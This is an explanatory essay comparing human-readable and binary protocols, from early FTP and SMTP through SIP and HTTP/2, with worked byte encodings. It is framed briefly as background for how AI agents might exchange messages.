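# Human-readable and binary protocols as a precedent for messages between AI agents

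## What are text and binary protocols, and how do they differ?

A protocol is a set of rules that two programs follow when they exchange messages. Email, the web and the services inside a data centre all run on protocols. In a text protocol, the messages are printable characters that a person can read directly. In a binary protocol, the bytes stand for numbers, lengths and codes, and a person needs a program to decode them. Engineers have argued for about fifty years over which kind to use. Text is easier to read and check, while binary usually takes less space and less work to process.

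*On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) lists six tasks that a protocol performs: marking where each message begins and ends (framing), representing its content (encoding), reporting errors, handling independent exchanges, identifying the parties, and protecting the exchange from outsiders. The choice between text and binary mainly affects the first two.

A program arranges data in memory for its own use and has to turn that data into a sequence of bytes before sending it. This step is called serialization, and the receiver's reverse step is called deserialization. The wire format is the exact sequence of bytes sent between the two programs. A schema is a separate description of the fields in a message, with their names, numbers and types.

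Many messages also have an envelope, which addresses and labels them, and a payload, which is the content. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the email transport standard, defines a mail object as an envelope plus content. The envelope holds the recipients' addresses and an address for error reports. A server that passes mail along uses the envelope to find the next stop and doesn't need to interpret the content, so a readable envelope can carry an unreadable payload.

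### One record in both forms

Take a record with one field, named a, whose value is 150. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), which Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, describes as lightweight and text-based, represents the record as `{"a":150}`. Each character takes one byte in ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation, so the message takes nine bytes. In hexadecimal, which shows every byte as two base-sixteen digits, they are:

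`7B 22 61 22 3A 31 35 30 7D`

Three of the nine bytes (31 35 30) encode the digits of the number. The other six encode the name, its quotation marks, the colon and the braces.

Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, is a serialization system that Google built for its own services and released as open source in 2008. It encodes the same record in three bytes, `08 96 01`. The sender and receiver first agree on a schema, kept in a .proto file, with the line `int32 a = 1`, which defines field number 1 as an integer named `a`. Since both sides already have the name, the message doesn't include it.

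Protocol Buffers' *Encoding* page works through this example. The first byte, 08, is the key. It combines the field number with a wire type, a code the receiver uses to find the end of the value. The formula `(field_number << 3) | wire_type` shifts the field number three binary places to the left, which multiplies it by eight, and puts the wire type in the three emptied places. Here the field number is 1 and the wire type for a variable-length integer is 0, so the key is 1 × 8 + 0 = 8.

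The bytes 96 01 hold the value as a variable-length integer, or varint. A fixed 64-bit integer takes eight bytes even when its value is 3. A varint takes between one and ten, and small numbers take the fewest. Each byte gives seven bits to the number and uses its highest bit as a flag, where 1 means that another byte follows and 0 means that this byte is the last. The number 150 needs eight bits, one too many for a single byte:

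```
150 in binary                    10010110
as two groups of seven bits      0000001   0010110
lowest group first               0010110   0000001
with the flags in front         10010110  00000001
in hexadecimal                        96        01
```

To decode it, the receiver drops the flags, puts the groups back in order and adds 128 + 16 + 4 + 2 to get 150. The byte 96 is also 150 written in hexadecimal. This coincidence holds for every number from 128 to 255, because the flag replaces the 128 bit, which is also 1 in those numbers. The key is a varint too, so field numbers from 1 to 15 fit in a one-byte key and larger ones need more bytes.

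The ratio of nine to three does not hold for every message. If a text field b, with field number 2, contains "testing", protobuf encodes it in nine bytes, `12 07 74 65 73 74 69 6E 67`, while the JSON `{"b":"testing"}` takes fifteen. The last seven protobuf bytes are the letters themselves, exactly as in the JSON. The saving comes entirely from the name and punctuation, so it becomes negligible as the text grows longer.

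A binary message can even be larger than its text equivalent. Protobuf's int32 type stores a negative number in ten bytes, so a = −2 takes eleven bytes with its key, while `{"a":-2}` takes eight. For fields that are often negative, protobuf offers another type, sint32, which uses a "zigzag" rule to turn a positive number p into 2p and a negative number n into 2|n| − 1. The value −2 becomes 3, and the record shrinks to two bytes, `08 03`.

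### Reading the bytes without the schema

Suppose an engineer captures the bytes `08 96 01` on a network and has no .proto file. The engineer can tell from the key that the field is number 1 and holds a varint, and can decode the varint as 150. But the bytes don't include the field's name, `a`, or indicate which of the eight types that share wire type 0 the field has. In an int32 field, 150 is the value itself. In a sint32 field it is the zigzag code for 75, and in an enumeration it is an entry in a list the engineer has never seen. Protoscope, a tool for displaying raw protobuf data, can therefore print only `1: 150`.

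Larger structures are ambiguous in the same way. In the bytes `1A 03 08 96 01`, `1A 03` means "field 3, three bytes long", and `08 96 01` is the content. That content could be a record inside a record, with a = 150, or a list of two integers, 8 and 150, because protobuf uses the same wire type for both.

A message is self-describing when it carries its own field names, so that a reader can understand it without a schema. Both text and binary formats can be self-describing or depend on a schema. JSON is self-describing text, and protobuf is a binary format that depends on a schema. MessagePack and CBOR are binary formats that need no schema, as protobuf.kmcd.dev, a developer's reference site, notes. MessagePack encodes the example as five bytes, `81 A1 61 CC 96`, where 61 is the field name, a. A line of comma-separated numbers without column headings is text, but it means little to anyone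 who lacks the headings.

A sender can also make a protobuf message self-describing by attaching its schema. Protocol Buffers' *Techniques* explains how, and says the library leaves this feature out because Google never had a use for it internally. That is unsurprising, since Google's programs already have the .proto files at both ends. Even a self-describing message can leave the meaning of its fields unclear. Someone who doesn't know the format can see that `{"a":150}` has a field labeled `a`, but not whether `a` is a temperature or a price.

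The right .proto file removes the doubt about `08 96 01`. It defines field 1 as an int32 named a, so every correct decoder applies the rules above and gets 150. An exact decoder is a program that always recovers the full content of an encoded message without guessing. Anyone with the matching schema and a common tool can read a Protobuf message in full, even though it looks opaque on the wire. Protocol Buffers' *Overview* explains that old code ignores fields added after its own version of the schema. This lets companies upgrade their programs one at a time, but a person who inspects traffic through an outdated schema may miss part of a message.

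### Where one message ends and the next begins

Bytes usually arrive over a connection as one continuous stream, which the receiver has to split into messages. Protobuf messages don't mark where they end. If a sender transmits a = 150 and then a = 1 with nothing between them, the receiver gets `08 96 01 08 01` and can read it as a single message in which field 1 occurs twice. Protobuf keeps the last value in that case, so the result is a = 1 and the 150 is lost without an error.

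The usual remedy is a length prefix, where the sender puts the size of each message in front of it. The same stream becomes `03 08 96 01 02 08 01`. The receiver reads the 3 and takes the next three bytes as the first message, then reads the 2 and takes the next two bytes as the second.

Email instead uses a delimiter, a special sequence that marks the end. In SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, a line containing a single dot ends the message. A user might well type such a line, so the protocol needs a way to send it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) requires the sender to add a dot to the front of any line that begins with one. The receiver treats a lone dot as the end of the message and deletes the first dot of any longer line that begins with one. In an example on cr.yp.to, a line that starts with three dots is sent with four.

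Rose compares the trade-offs of delimiters and length prefixes. A delimiter lets the sender start transmitting before it has the whole message, but both sides must scan every line for dots. With a length prefix, neither side needs to look at the content, which can then be any bytes, but the sender must know the full length before it starts. Designers can relax this requirement by cutting a long message into pieces and giving each piece its own length.

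The two methods also fail differently. If an error changes a length, the receiver splits the stream in the wrong place and loses track of where every later message begins, according to networking slides from Pomona College. With markers, the receiver loses a message or two and recovers at the next valid marker, according to course material from UCLouvain, a Belgian university. Both sources describe low-level links on which noise can corrupt bits. Over a reliable connection, such errors are more likely to come from a bug in one of the programs.

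Delimiters suit text and length prefixes suit binary data, but designers mix them. Earlier versions of HTTP, the protocol of the web, have readable header lines that give the length of the body as a decimal number. HTTP/2 divides messages into binary frames with length prefixes.

### Four properties that people run together

Arguments for text or binary often combine four properties of a message: its size, the computation needed to process it, its freedom from ambiguity, and its inspectability, meaning how easily a person can find out what it says. Inspectability is useful for both debugging and oversight. The same small record shows how much the four properties can vary independently.

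| Encoding of a = 150 | Bytes on the wire | Size | What a person needs to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | `7B 22 61 22 3A 31 35 30 7D` | 9 | Any text viewer |
| MessagePack | `81 A1 61 CC 96` | 5 | A decoder |
| Protobuf, int32 | `08 96 01` | 3 | A decoder and the schema |
| Protobuf, fixed32 | `0D 96 00 00 00` | 5 | A decoder and the schema |
| Protobuf int32, then base64 | `43 4A 59 42` (CJYB) | 4 | Two decoders and the schema |

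A smaller encoding can take more work to read, even within one binary format. Protobuf's fixed32 type always uses four bytes for a number, which wastes space on 150, but a program can copy those bytes more or less directly into memory. A varint stores 150 in fewer bytes, but the program must test a flag in each one. JSON takes still more work, since the receiver must find the punctuation that ends the number and calculate its value from the decimal digits.

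Compression also trades readability for smaller messages. Protobuf does not compress its messages, but a sender can compress either format as a separate step. Compressing one tiny record is useless because the common gzip format adds at least 18 bytes, twice the length of the JSON. In a long list of JSON records, the same field names recur thousands of times, and compression removes much of this repetition. Nobody can read the compressed JSON on the wire, but decompression restores every character.

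Binary encodings can still be ambiguous. A protobuf sender may put the fields in any order, so two messages with identical content can differ in their bytes, and a program must decode both to compare them safely. JSON also allows the same data to be written in different ways, since `{ "a" : 150 }` means the same with or without the added spaces. A more serious ambiguity for a reader is that the same protobuf bytes can mean either 150 or 75, and only the schema can settle which.

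Base64, the last row of the table, is printable but not readable. SMTP originally carried only lines of ASCII characters, so people who wanted to mail pictures or programs needed a way to write arbitrary bytes as text. Base64 divides every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and represents each group with one of 64 printable characters. The protobuf bytes `08 96 01` become the groups 2, 9, 24 and 1, which are written as `CJYB`. Using four characters for every three bytes adds about 33 percent to the size (Freed and Borenstein, 1996, *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part One*), and the line breaks that email requires raise this to nearly 37 percent for a long attachment.

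Base64 text is larger than the binary data it encodes, no easier for a person to understand, and sometimes misleading. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, warns that users have posted records of network exchanges without realizing that the base64 in them contained a password, which anyone could decode. Josefsson also says programs should reject characters outside the base64 alphabet unless another specification allows them, because someone could use ignored characters to smuggle information. Freed and Borenstein's email rules require programs to ignore such characters. Two correct programs can therefore treat the same printable text differently, and a person reading it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

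The choice between readable and compact messages has come up again with AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions and may exchange messages. Agents mostly communicate in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. An agent can also send a latent message, which is made of a model's internal numerical states rather than words. Latent messages may save computation, but people cannot read them.

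## Why did early Internet applications use text?

Early Internet applications used text mainly because people needed to type the commands. A typical user of the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the Internet, sat at a teletype, an electric typewriter that sent each keystroke over a line and printed whatever came back. Engineers first worked out how to connect these terminals to distant computers, then based file transfer, mail and eventually the web on the same method.

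### Telnet and file transfer

Telnet lets a person at one computer type into another. Terminals differed from site to site, so Telnet's designers defined one imaginary terminal for the whole network. *Telnet Protocol* (O'Sullivan, 1971) called it the Network Virtual Terminal and gave it the full ASCII character set. Each character's seven-bit code is sent in an eight-bit byte whose top bit is zero. The letter A, for example, has the code 1000001 and is sent as 01000001. The designers expected programs as well as terminals to communicate this way, according to the RFC Editor's *Telnet Protocol specification*.

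The File Transfer Protocol (FTP) began with binary commands. In the 1971 design, the first byte of a request was a numeric code: 01 to retrieve a file, 02 to store one, 03 to delete one. The file's name followed in ASCII. Users needed a program to produce the codes, but some had none. They reached the ARPANET through a terminal IMP, or TIP, a small machine that connected terminals to the network and left all real computing to the computers at the other end.

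In *Another Look at Data and File Transfer Protocols* (1972), Abhay Bhushan, an engineer at MIT, proposed replacing the codes with printable words. He argued that many more people would use FTP if they could do so without a special program. The server would become more complicated, but the program on the user's side would become simpler or unnecessary. A workshop at MIT adopted the idea that same month. According to Bhushan's *Data and File Transfer Workshop Notes* (1972), the workshop chose words so that users at a terminal could type the commands directly, but the designers would still optimize the exchange for programs.

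The workshop also put file data on a separate connection, where it didn't have to be text. Readable commands therefore added little time to a transfer. Bhushan had measured speeds of 2,000 to 20,000 bits per second between ARPANET computers, so a 20-character command, 160 bits long, took less than a tenth of a second at the slowest speed. Bob Braden of UCLA told the workshop that the average remote job on the university's computer produced 700,000 bits of output, which would take almost six minutes to send at that speed. Sending bulk data through Telnet was even slower, at 200 to 2,000 bits per second, because most receiving programs examined every character.

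The specification that came out of the workshop, Bhushan's *The File Transfer Protocol* (1972), split each server reply into a numeric code for programs and a line of text for people. Mail later used the same arrangement.

### A mail session typed by hand

Jon Postel, who had attended the MIT workshop, wrote the 1982 specification of SMTP, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*. To send a message by hand, a person opens a Telnet connection to port 25 of a mail server (the port number tells the server which service the caller wants) and types lines like these:

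```
HELO example.com
MAIL FROM:<smith@example.com>
RCPT TO:<jones@example.net>
DATA
Subject: Hello

The meeting is at noon.
.
QUIT
```

HELO identifies the sending computer. MAIL and RCPT give the envelope's sender and recipient addresses. The server replies with the code 250 to each of these commands that it accepts. It replies to DATA with 354, meaning the sender can start the message. After the closing dot, another 250 confirms that the server has accepted the message.

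The replies make failures easy to diagnose. In one of Postel's examples, Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown. The server answers `550 No such user here` for Green, so only Jones and Brown get the mail. The sending program needs only the number. The specification's section on replies explains that the words are meant for the human user and that the program may discard them. Engineers debugged mail servers through such sessions for decades. A complete one appears in *Where text protocols came from, and why they're not going anywhere* (2021), from APNIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

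SMTP's commands are still text, but a plain Telnet connection is no longer always enough to read them. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026), a draft standard, requires mail programs to support encrypted connections, which a person can read only with a program that handles the encryption. The draft also requires support for eight-bit message text, which removes the seven-bit limit.

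The first web protocol was simpler than SMTP. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, described it as following the "telnet protocol style". A browser sent one line containing the word GET and a page's address. The server returned the page and closed the connection. If something went wrong, it returned an explanation in the same form as a page, with no error code. A person could recognize the error by reading it, but a program couldn't reliably distinguish it from the requested page. W3C's *HTTP 1992* (1992) describes the next version, which added a version number and email-style headers. HTTP later adopted three-digit reply codes as well.

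### Protocols that were binary from the start

Underneath these applications, the Internet was already binary. APNIC points out that IP, which carries packets across networks, has always used binary packets. So has TCP, which turns those packets into a reliable stream. DNS, which looks up the addresses behind names, and BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, have also always used binary messages. NFS, a 1980s system for using files on another computer, was binary from the beginning too.

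People rarely had a reason to type these messages, and programs handled them in great numbers or under tight time limits. Rose notes that a DNS exchange usually consists of one request and one response, each small enough for a single packet. NFS designers worry a great deal about delay because, on a well-configured local network, a disk reached through NFS should feel like the computer's own. Mail servers can tolerate more delay, since their users hardly notice an extra second.

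The choice between text and binary therefore depended on the layer and the job. Engineers chose text for commands even when links were at their slowest. Scarce bandwidth alone did not lead them to use binary, because commands made up so little of the traffic.

### The case for text

By about 2000, terminals were no longer the reason for preferring text, and engineers defended it on principle. Rose considers extensibility more important than efficient headers in application protocols. A mail header is a name, a colon and a value, such as `Subject: Hello`, and anyone can add a new kind of header by inventing a name for it. Designers could make headers more compact by limiting the permitted names and values, but they would lose some of this freedom. Rose adds that the trade-off would be different for a network protocol, which is consistent with mail using text headers and IP using binary ones.

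Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist who helped design the text-based telephone protocol SIP, writes in Columbia University's *Textual vs. Binary Protocols* that names also reduce collisions. Two teams that extend a protocol independently may both take the next free number, but they are less likely to choose the same word. He adds that programmers can handle text in scripting languages such as Perl and Python, and that text avoids differences in how computers order the bytes of a number.

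Rose chose XML, a text format that labels data with named tags, for the messages in BXXP, his general-purpose framework. He accepted that more efficient formats existed but thought ease of use mattered more, and many people already knew XML and had tools for it. This argument supports any familiar format, including a binary one. Rose reports that the designers of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, kept a binary notation partly because they did not want to spend three years explaining an alternative to developers.

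Eric Raymond makes the best-known case for text in *The Art of UNIX Programming* (2003). In the section *The Importance of Being Textual*, he advises anyone who feels the urge to design a complex binary format "to lie down until the feeling passes". He recommends that engineers who worry about size keep the text and compress it, because text compresses quickly and well. His example is the Unix password file, which holds one line of text for each user. Packing its numbers and passwords into binary would save only about 8 percent of the space, whereas keeping the file as text lets an administrator edit it in any text editor and search it with ordinary tools.

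Raymond also argues that text formats are easier to extend. IPv4, the older version of IP, allows exactly 32 bits for an address, and the move to 128 bits required a major redesign. A text format can hold a longer number, although old programs may still need changes to accept it. The example is slightly awkward because IP is a network protocol, where Rose would give efficiency more weight. Raymond accepts binary formats in some cases, such as large images and protocols with strict limits on delay, and praises the binary image format PNG as a thoughtful design.

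### Parsing cost and ambiguity

Jim Gettys helped design the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen. In a reply included in Raymond's book, he notes that the smallest X request takes 4 bytes, while the smallest HTTP request takes about 100. A computer can carry out an X request in roughly 100 instructions, whereas a developer of the Apache web server had proudly reported getting an HTTP request down to 7,000. The comparison exaggerates the overhead of text, because serving a web page involves different work from drawing a line. Still, compression doesn't reduce the processing, because the receiver has to decompress the text and then parse it anyway.

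Text is not always slower to process, however. Christian Huitema, whose comments Schulzrinne includes, observes that a program that needs one value can go straight to its line and ignore the rest, while binary decoders of the time usually unpacked the whole message. Huitema adds that a program can keep a ready-made text message and insert the one number that changes with each call. In a nested binary format, changing the length of one element can change the lengths of all the elements that contain it.

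MacIver (2012) disputes the argument that standard tools are a reason to use text. Standard Unix tools work well on data with one record per line and badly on most other text. To use them on JSON, a programmer first needs a converter, such as jsonpipe. MacIver asks why the original data has to be text if it must go through a converter anyway.

A message written as text can also depart from its specification in many small ways, such as an extra space or a missing line ending, and early designers encouraged programs to cope with these errors. Berners-Lee's protocol already made one of the two line-ending characters optional. The general rule is Postel's robustness principle: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. In the session that APNIC reproduces, the person typing left out the angle brackets that Postel requires around addresses, and the server accepted the addresses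 anyway.

Rose doubts that this generosity helps in the long run. Suppose a programmer writes a new mail program with a small mistake. The first servers it connects to accept the faulty messages, so nobody notices the mistake and the program spreads. Programs with other mistakes spread the same way. Eventually the programs connect to a stricter server, and mail fails between systems that had seemed to work for years. Rose recommends explicit consistency checks, even though they take extra processing. Each BXXP message carries a sequence number, a byte count and an end marker, which together catch most programming errors.

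Schulzrinne considers the same tolerance an advantage of text, because a program can often recover from a mistake in a text message, while a length that is off by one byte usually makes an entire binary message unintelligible. This helps the recipient, but a total failure exposes the bug early, when its author can still fix it easily. A text parser can also be strict, so text's tendency to hide bugs comes partly from programmers' habits. Those habits affected HTTP/1.1, whose loose parsing rules later allowed two programs to place the end of the same message at different points.

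### The test case of Internet telephony

In the late 1990s, engineers had two competing ways to set up telephone calls over the Internet. H.323 came from the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephone networks. It used tightly packed binary messages defined in a schema language called ASN.1. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) came from the Internet Engineering Task Force and used lines of text like those in mail and HTTP. Both used a separate binary protocol to carry the sound, so they were alternatives only for the messages that start and manage a call.

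Schulzrinne found that SIP, a text protocol, could set up a call in fewer bytes than H.323, a binary one. An H.323 call setup with Microsoft's NetMeeting program took roughly 1,000 bytes, not counting TCP headers, while a roughly equivalent set of three SIP messages took less, even with full header names. Schulzrinne concluded that a protocol's design often affects the size of its messages more than the encoding does. A compact encoding can't make up for sending a lot of unnecessary information. Names and web addresses, which are common in SIP, also shrink very little in binary.

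This comparison covers only one program's traffic, comes from someone who helped design SIP, and gives no exact figure for SIP. A binary version of SIP's own design would presumably have been smaller still. Even so, the comparison shows that the encoding alone isn't enough to predict the size. Schulzrinne also reports that a small SIP parser took about 120 microseconds per request on a Sun workstation of the period, or about 8,000 requests a second.

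Tsahi Levent-Levi, who had worked on H.323, recalled in BlogGeek.me's *Is the Web Finally Growing up and Going Binary?* (2015) that SIP "conquered the market" because developers could debug it by looking at the network, but added that people forgot to mention how hard it is for a machine to parse text properly. Packetizer, a site with material from the H.323 side, objects that SIP messages sometimes exceed the largest packet a link can carry, which causes delays and losses. Packetizer also quotes Jonathan Rosenberg, a co-author of SIP, who called the large messages "problematic" for mobile handsets, mainly because of delay. Engineers responded by compressing SIP, the remedy Raymond recommends.

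SIP had other advantages over H.323 besides readability. Microsoft's *SIP vs H.323* notes that SIP covers only the start of a session and leaves the rest to other protocols, and that its text commands followed a scheme that had already succeeded on the web. Tools also mattered, since Schulzrinne knew of no free compiler for the packed binary rules that H.323 used. SIP also had a formal way for two programs to negotiate which features they both supported, according to Columbia University's *Comparison of H.323 and SIP*. But SIP was defined more loosely, so developers interpreted it differently and their products did not always work together.

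H.323's supporters thought its complexity was justified. Paul Jones, who edited the standard, argued in *Response to "SIP and H.323"* (2001) that telephone companies needed what H.323 provided. In another reply, written while the contest was still open, he maintained that H.323 was the clear leader in telephony and that SIP was better suited to instant messaging. So SIP started behind in the market it later won. The two protocols differed in so many ways that the outcome can't show that SIP won because it used text. But the mobile industry, which had more reason than most to save bytes, planned to put SIP in its handsets despite the size of the messages.

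## Why did HTTP/2 give up text?

For more than twenty years, browsers requested web pages in lines of text that a person could type. HTTP/2, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2015, replaced those lines with binary frames. Its designers mainly wanted many requests to share one connection without delaying one another. Binary encoding made this easier to build, but most of the measured gain in speed came from sharing the connection.

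### Responses that wait for each other

A web page usually consists of many files. *How speedy is SPDY?* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2014) found a median of 30 files per home page across 200 popular sites. Over HTTP/1.1, a browser can send several requests on one connection without waiting for the responses. But the server has to send the responses in the order of the requests, because a response carries no label that links it to its request.

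Suppose the browser requests a one-megabyte photograph and then a small stylesheet, which it needs before it can draw the page. On a line that carries 10 million bits per second, the photograph takes 0.8 seconds to arrive, and the stylesheet must wait until then. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

Browsers worked around the problem by opening up to six connections to each site, but each connection took time to set up, and they all competed for the same bandwidth. Web developers also worked around it by merging small images into one large one, or by spreading files over several domain names so that browsers would open even more connections.

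HTTP/1.1 headers are also repetitive. The server doesn't have to remember earlier requests, so the browser sends much the same headers every time, including cookies, the small pieces of data that sites use to recognize a visitor. *http2 explained*, a guide by curl developer Daniel Stenberg, notes that some requests grew larger than the amount TCP lets a new connection send at first. The browser then had to wait a round trip for an acknowledgment before it could finish sending the request.

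Google announced a replacement called SPDY in 2009. Google aimed to halve page load times without requiring site owners to change their content. The IETF later used SPDY as the starting point for HTTP/2.

### One request in both forms

In HTTP/1.1, a minimal request for the home page of www.example.com looks like this:

```
GET / HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
```

With its line endings and the blank line that closes the headers, the request takes 41 bytes. HTTP/2 can send it in 26:

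```
00 00 11                                 payload length: 17 bytes
01                                       type: HEADERS
05                                       flags: headers and request complete
00 00 00 01                              stream 1
82                                       :method: GET
86                                       :scheme: http
84                                       :path: /
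41                                       :authority, with this value:
8C F1 E3 C2 E5 F2 3A 6B A0 AB 90 F4 FF   www.example.com
```

Every frame starts with a nine-byte header that has the same layout. *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022), the current standard, assigns 24 bits to the length, 8 to the type, 8 to the flags and 31 to the stream number, and leaves one bit unused.

The stream number solves the waiting problem. A stream carries one request and its response, and all their frames have the same number. The server can cut the photograph into frames, send one, send the stylesheet, and then go on with the photograph. The browser uses the numbers to put the pieces back together. Mixing frames from different streams in this way is called multiplexing. A frame holds at most 16,384 bytes unless the receiver allows more, and a frame of that size takes about 13 milliseconds to send on the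 same line. The stylesheet therefore waits about 13 milliseconds instead of 800. The frame header adds less than 0.06 percent to a full frame.

The other 17 bytes are the headers in HPACK, a compression format that Roberto Peon of Google and Hervé Ruellan designed for HTTP/2. The byte values come from an example in their standard. The client and server both start with a fixed table of 61 common headers. The byte 82 is 10000010 in binary. Its first bit means the table contains the whole header, and the other seven bits refer to entry 2, which is `:method: GET`. The bytes 86 and 84 refer to entries 6 and 4 in the same way.

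The table has no entry for the host name www.example.com, so the byte 41 takes only the name `:authority` from entry 1, and the value follows. A Huffman code, which uses fewer bits for common characters, fits the value's 15 characters into 12 bytes. The byte 8C before them gives their length and marks them as Huffman-coded.

The byte `41` also means that both sides must add this header to a second table, which belongs to the connection. A later request can then refer to the whole header with the byte `BE`, which points to entry 62, the first after the 61 fixed entries. If the browser requests the same page again, the headers take only four bytes, `82 86 84 BE`. The frame header brings the total to 13 bytes, compared with 41 bytes in HTTP/1.1.

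This makes HPACK harder to inspect than protobuf in one respect. Someone who starts recording partway through a connection can look up 82 in the standard, but not BE, which refers to an earlier message missing from the recording. Decoding HTTP/2 exactly requires the connection's history as well as the rules.

SPDY originally compressed its headers with a general-purpose algorithm, much as Raymond recommends for text. This was unsafe, even over an encrypted connection. An attacker's web page could make a visitor's browser send requests to another site, with a guess at the visitor's secret cookie in the address. Compression shortens repeated text, so a request with a correct guess was slightly smaller. The attacker could see the size despite the encryption and work out the cookie one character at a time. With HPACK, an attacker can confirm a guess only if it matches an entire header value,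 according to http.dev's *HTTP/2*. HPACK also lets senders keep sensitive headers out of the tables.

HTTP/2 changed how messages are encoded, but methods such as GET, status codes such as 404 and the header fields still mean what they meant in HTTP/1.1. Thomson and Benfield show a response that begins `HTTP/1.1 304 Not Modified` in the old form and has `:status = 304` in the new one. The new form drops the words "Not Modified", which, like the text after a mail server's reply code, were only there for people.

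Software can therefore display an HTTP/2 message as familiar text without guessing at its content. According to hpbn.co, the online edition of a book by Ilya Grigorik, existing web applications also run over HTTP/2 without changes.

### The 2013 dispute

People on the working group's mailing list argued over binary encoding in January 2013. A reader named Pablo had seen the SPDY draft and asked the group to keep HTTP/2 in plain text, because binary data would make the headers very difficult to see. William Chan, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, replied that anyone who wanted text could use a utility to generate it.

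Peon (2013), in *The use of binary data in any part of HTTP 2.0*, denied that text was easier to debug. He argued that a short program can display a binary message, whereas text can be ambiguous, so a person reading it may misjudge how a program will parse it. He expected a binary parser and a display program together to need less code than most text parsers, and to run faster.

Eliot Lear defended text in the same discussion. With a text protocol, Lear (2013) wrote, "You just need fingers and telnet" to communicate with the other end, and he thought this had helped the Internet succeed. He also recalled that almost everyone using ASN.1, the binary notation behind H.323 and SNMP, had relied on a single implementation of its encoding rules, which led to a serious security problem across many products in 2002. Lear accepted that HTTP might need compression, but feared that a binary version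 would also end up with only a few encoders and decoders.

That fear didn't come true. Dozens of clients and servers already supported HTTP/2 by the time the IETF approved it, according to hpbn.co. The telnet argument had also become much weaker for the web, because encryption already hid the text on many connections.

Mark Nottingham, who chaired the group, passed on an IETF veteran's rule of thumb that a protocol should be textual if nothing important is lost, but the preference for text shouldn't constrain the design. He added that HTTP/2 would need excellent debugging tools.

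Tim Bray, who later edited the JSON standard, asked for numbers. James Snell replied that early work had cut header size by around 50 percent before any compression. Nottingham (2013) separated header encoding from message framing, two decisions that the others had combined. His own header proposal had been textual until a few days earlier. He thought text could work for framing too, though it would take a fair amount more space and processing. He added that size was easy to measure, while savings in processing depended on the software and where it ran.

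### Where the speed came from

Most of the published tests measured SPDY, which browsers have since dropped. Google's first tests loaded 25 leading websites over simulated home connections, and pages appeared up to 55 percent faster with SPDY. *A comparison of SPDY and HTTP performance* (2016), from Microsoft, tested a dummy page over a 10-megabit-per-second link. When a round trip took 100 milliseconds, SPDY cut the loading time by 39 percent. The comparison favored SPDY because the HTTP server's default settings closed the connection after each file.

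Guy Podjarny of Akamai, which delivers websites from servers around the world, found a smaller speedup on real sites. SPDY was only marginally faster than ordinary encrypted HTTP, according to Slashdot's *SPDY Not As Speedy As Hyped?*.

Wang and colleagues help explain the disagreement. They copied the home pages of 200 popular sites to their own server and varied the delay, the bandwidth and the share of packets lost. HTTP could use six connections, while SPDY used one. In the first round, their programs only transferred the files, so the results left out the time a browser spends running scripts and finding out what other files it needs. SPDY loaded about 70 percent of the pages faster than HTTP did, and roughly half of all pages twice as fast.

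The second round reproduced those delays, and much of the benefit disappeared. SPDY's improvement fell to 7 percent on slow links with long delays, and SPDY made little difference on fast links with short delays. On links with long delays, the worst-affected fifth of pages took at least 6 percent longer to load.

SPDY did worst when the network lost many packets. TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows that connection down. If it cuts the rate by 30 percent, a browser using SPDY's single connection loses 30 percent of its speed, while a browser using six equal HTTP connections loses only 5 percent because the other five are unaffected. In one test with 2 percent loss, HTTP beat SPDY by about half. Wang and colleagues largely removed SPDY's disadvantage by changing TCP so that one connection behaved more like six.

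The way a site arranged its servers also mattered. *Can SPDY really make the web faster* (2014) concluded that network conditions and website infrastructure were decisive. For example, SPDY could combine fewer requests on one connection when a site spread its files over many domains.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of SPDY's benefit to its use of a single connection, which avoids repeated setup and competition between parallel connections, and lets small files share packets. hpbn.co calls multiplexing the most important improvement in HTTP/2. It reports that in Firefox, 74 percent of active HTTP/1 connections carried just one request and response, compared with 25 percent of HTTP/2 connections.

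Header compression saves bytes when requests repeat the same names and cookies, and it can save a round trip when a large request would otherwise not fit in the first burst of packets. Neither benefit comes from binary framing itself. Binary framing isn't needed to run several exchanges over one connection either. A text header could carry a stream number, and Rose's BXXP had already used readable frame headers for this purpose.

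None of these tests compared binary frames with text frames that did the same job. The difference in loading time would probably be small, since even a 30-character text header adds less than 0.2 percent to a full frame. The better argument for binary frames is that they are simpler to parse. Stenberg explains that finding where a message starts and ends is one of the hardest parts of HTTP/1.1, because of optional spaces and the many ways to write the same thing. In HTTP/2, each frame starts with a nine-byte header that gives the length of the rest.

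### Google's position and Kamp's objections

A new web protocol is useless until both browsers and servers support it, and neither side gains much by going first. Google avoided this problem because it controlled the Chrome browser and some of the web's busiest servers. It could add its SPDY protocol to both, test it on real traffic and revise it without anyone else's agreement. By 2012, Firefox and Opera also supported SPDY, and Twitter and Facebook were using it. The IETF called for HTTP/2 proposals that March, considered three, and based its first draft, in November, on SPDY.

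Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote the web cache Varnish, opposed this from the start. In *Why HTTP/2.0 does not seem interesting* (Kamp, 2012), he praised SPDY as a prototype but wanted the IETF to throw it away and begin again. He was particularly concerned about load balancers, which distribute a busy site's traffic among its servers. A load balancer usually needs only the host name and perhaps the address, but SPDY would make it decompress all the headers to find them.

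HPACK takes less computation to decode than SPDY's compression, but part of this objection still applies. A receiver must process every block of headers, even for a request it intends to reject, or its table will no longer match the sender's. Thomson and Benfield also warn that the headers needed for routing can come near the end of a block.

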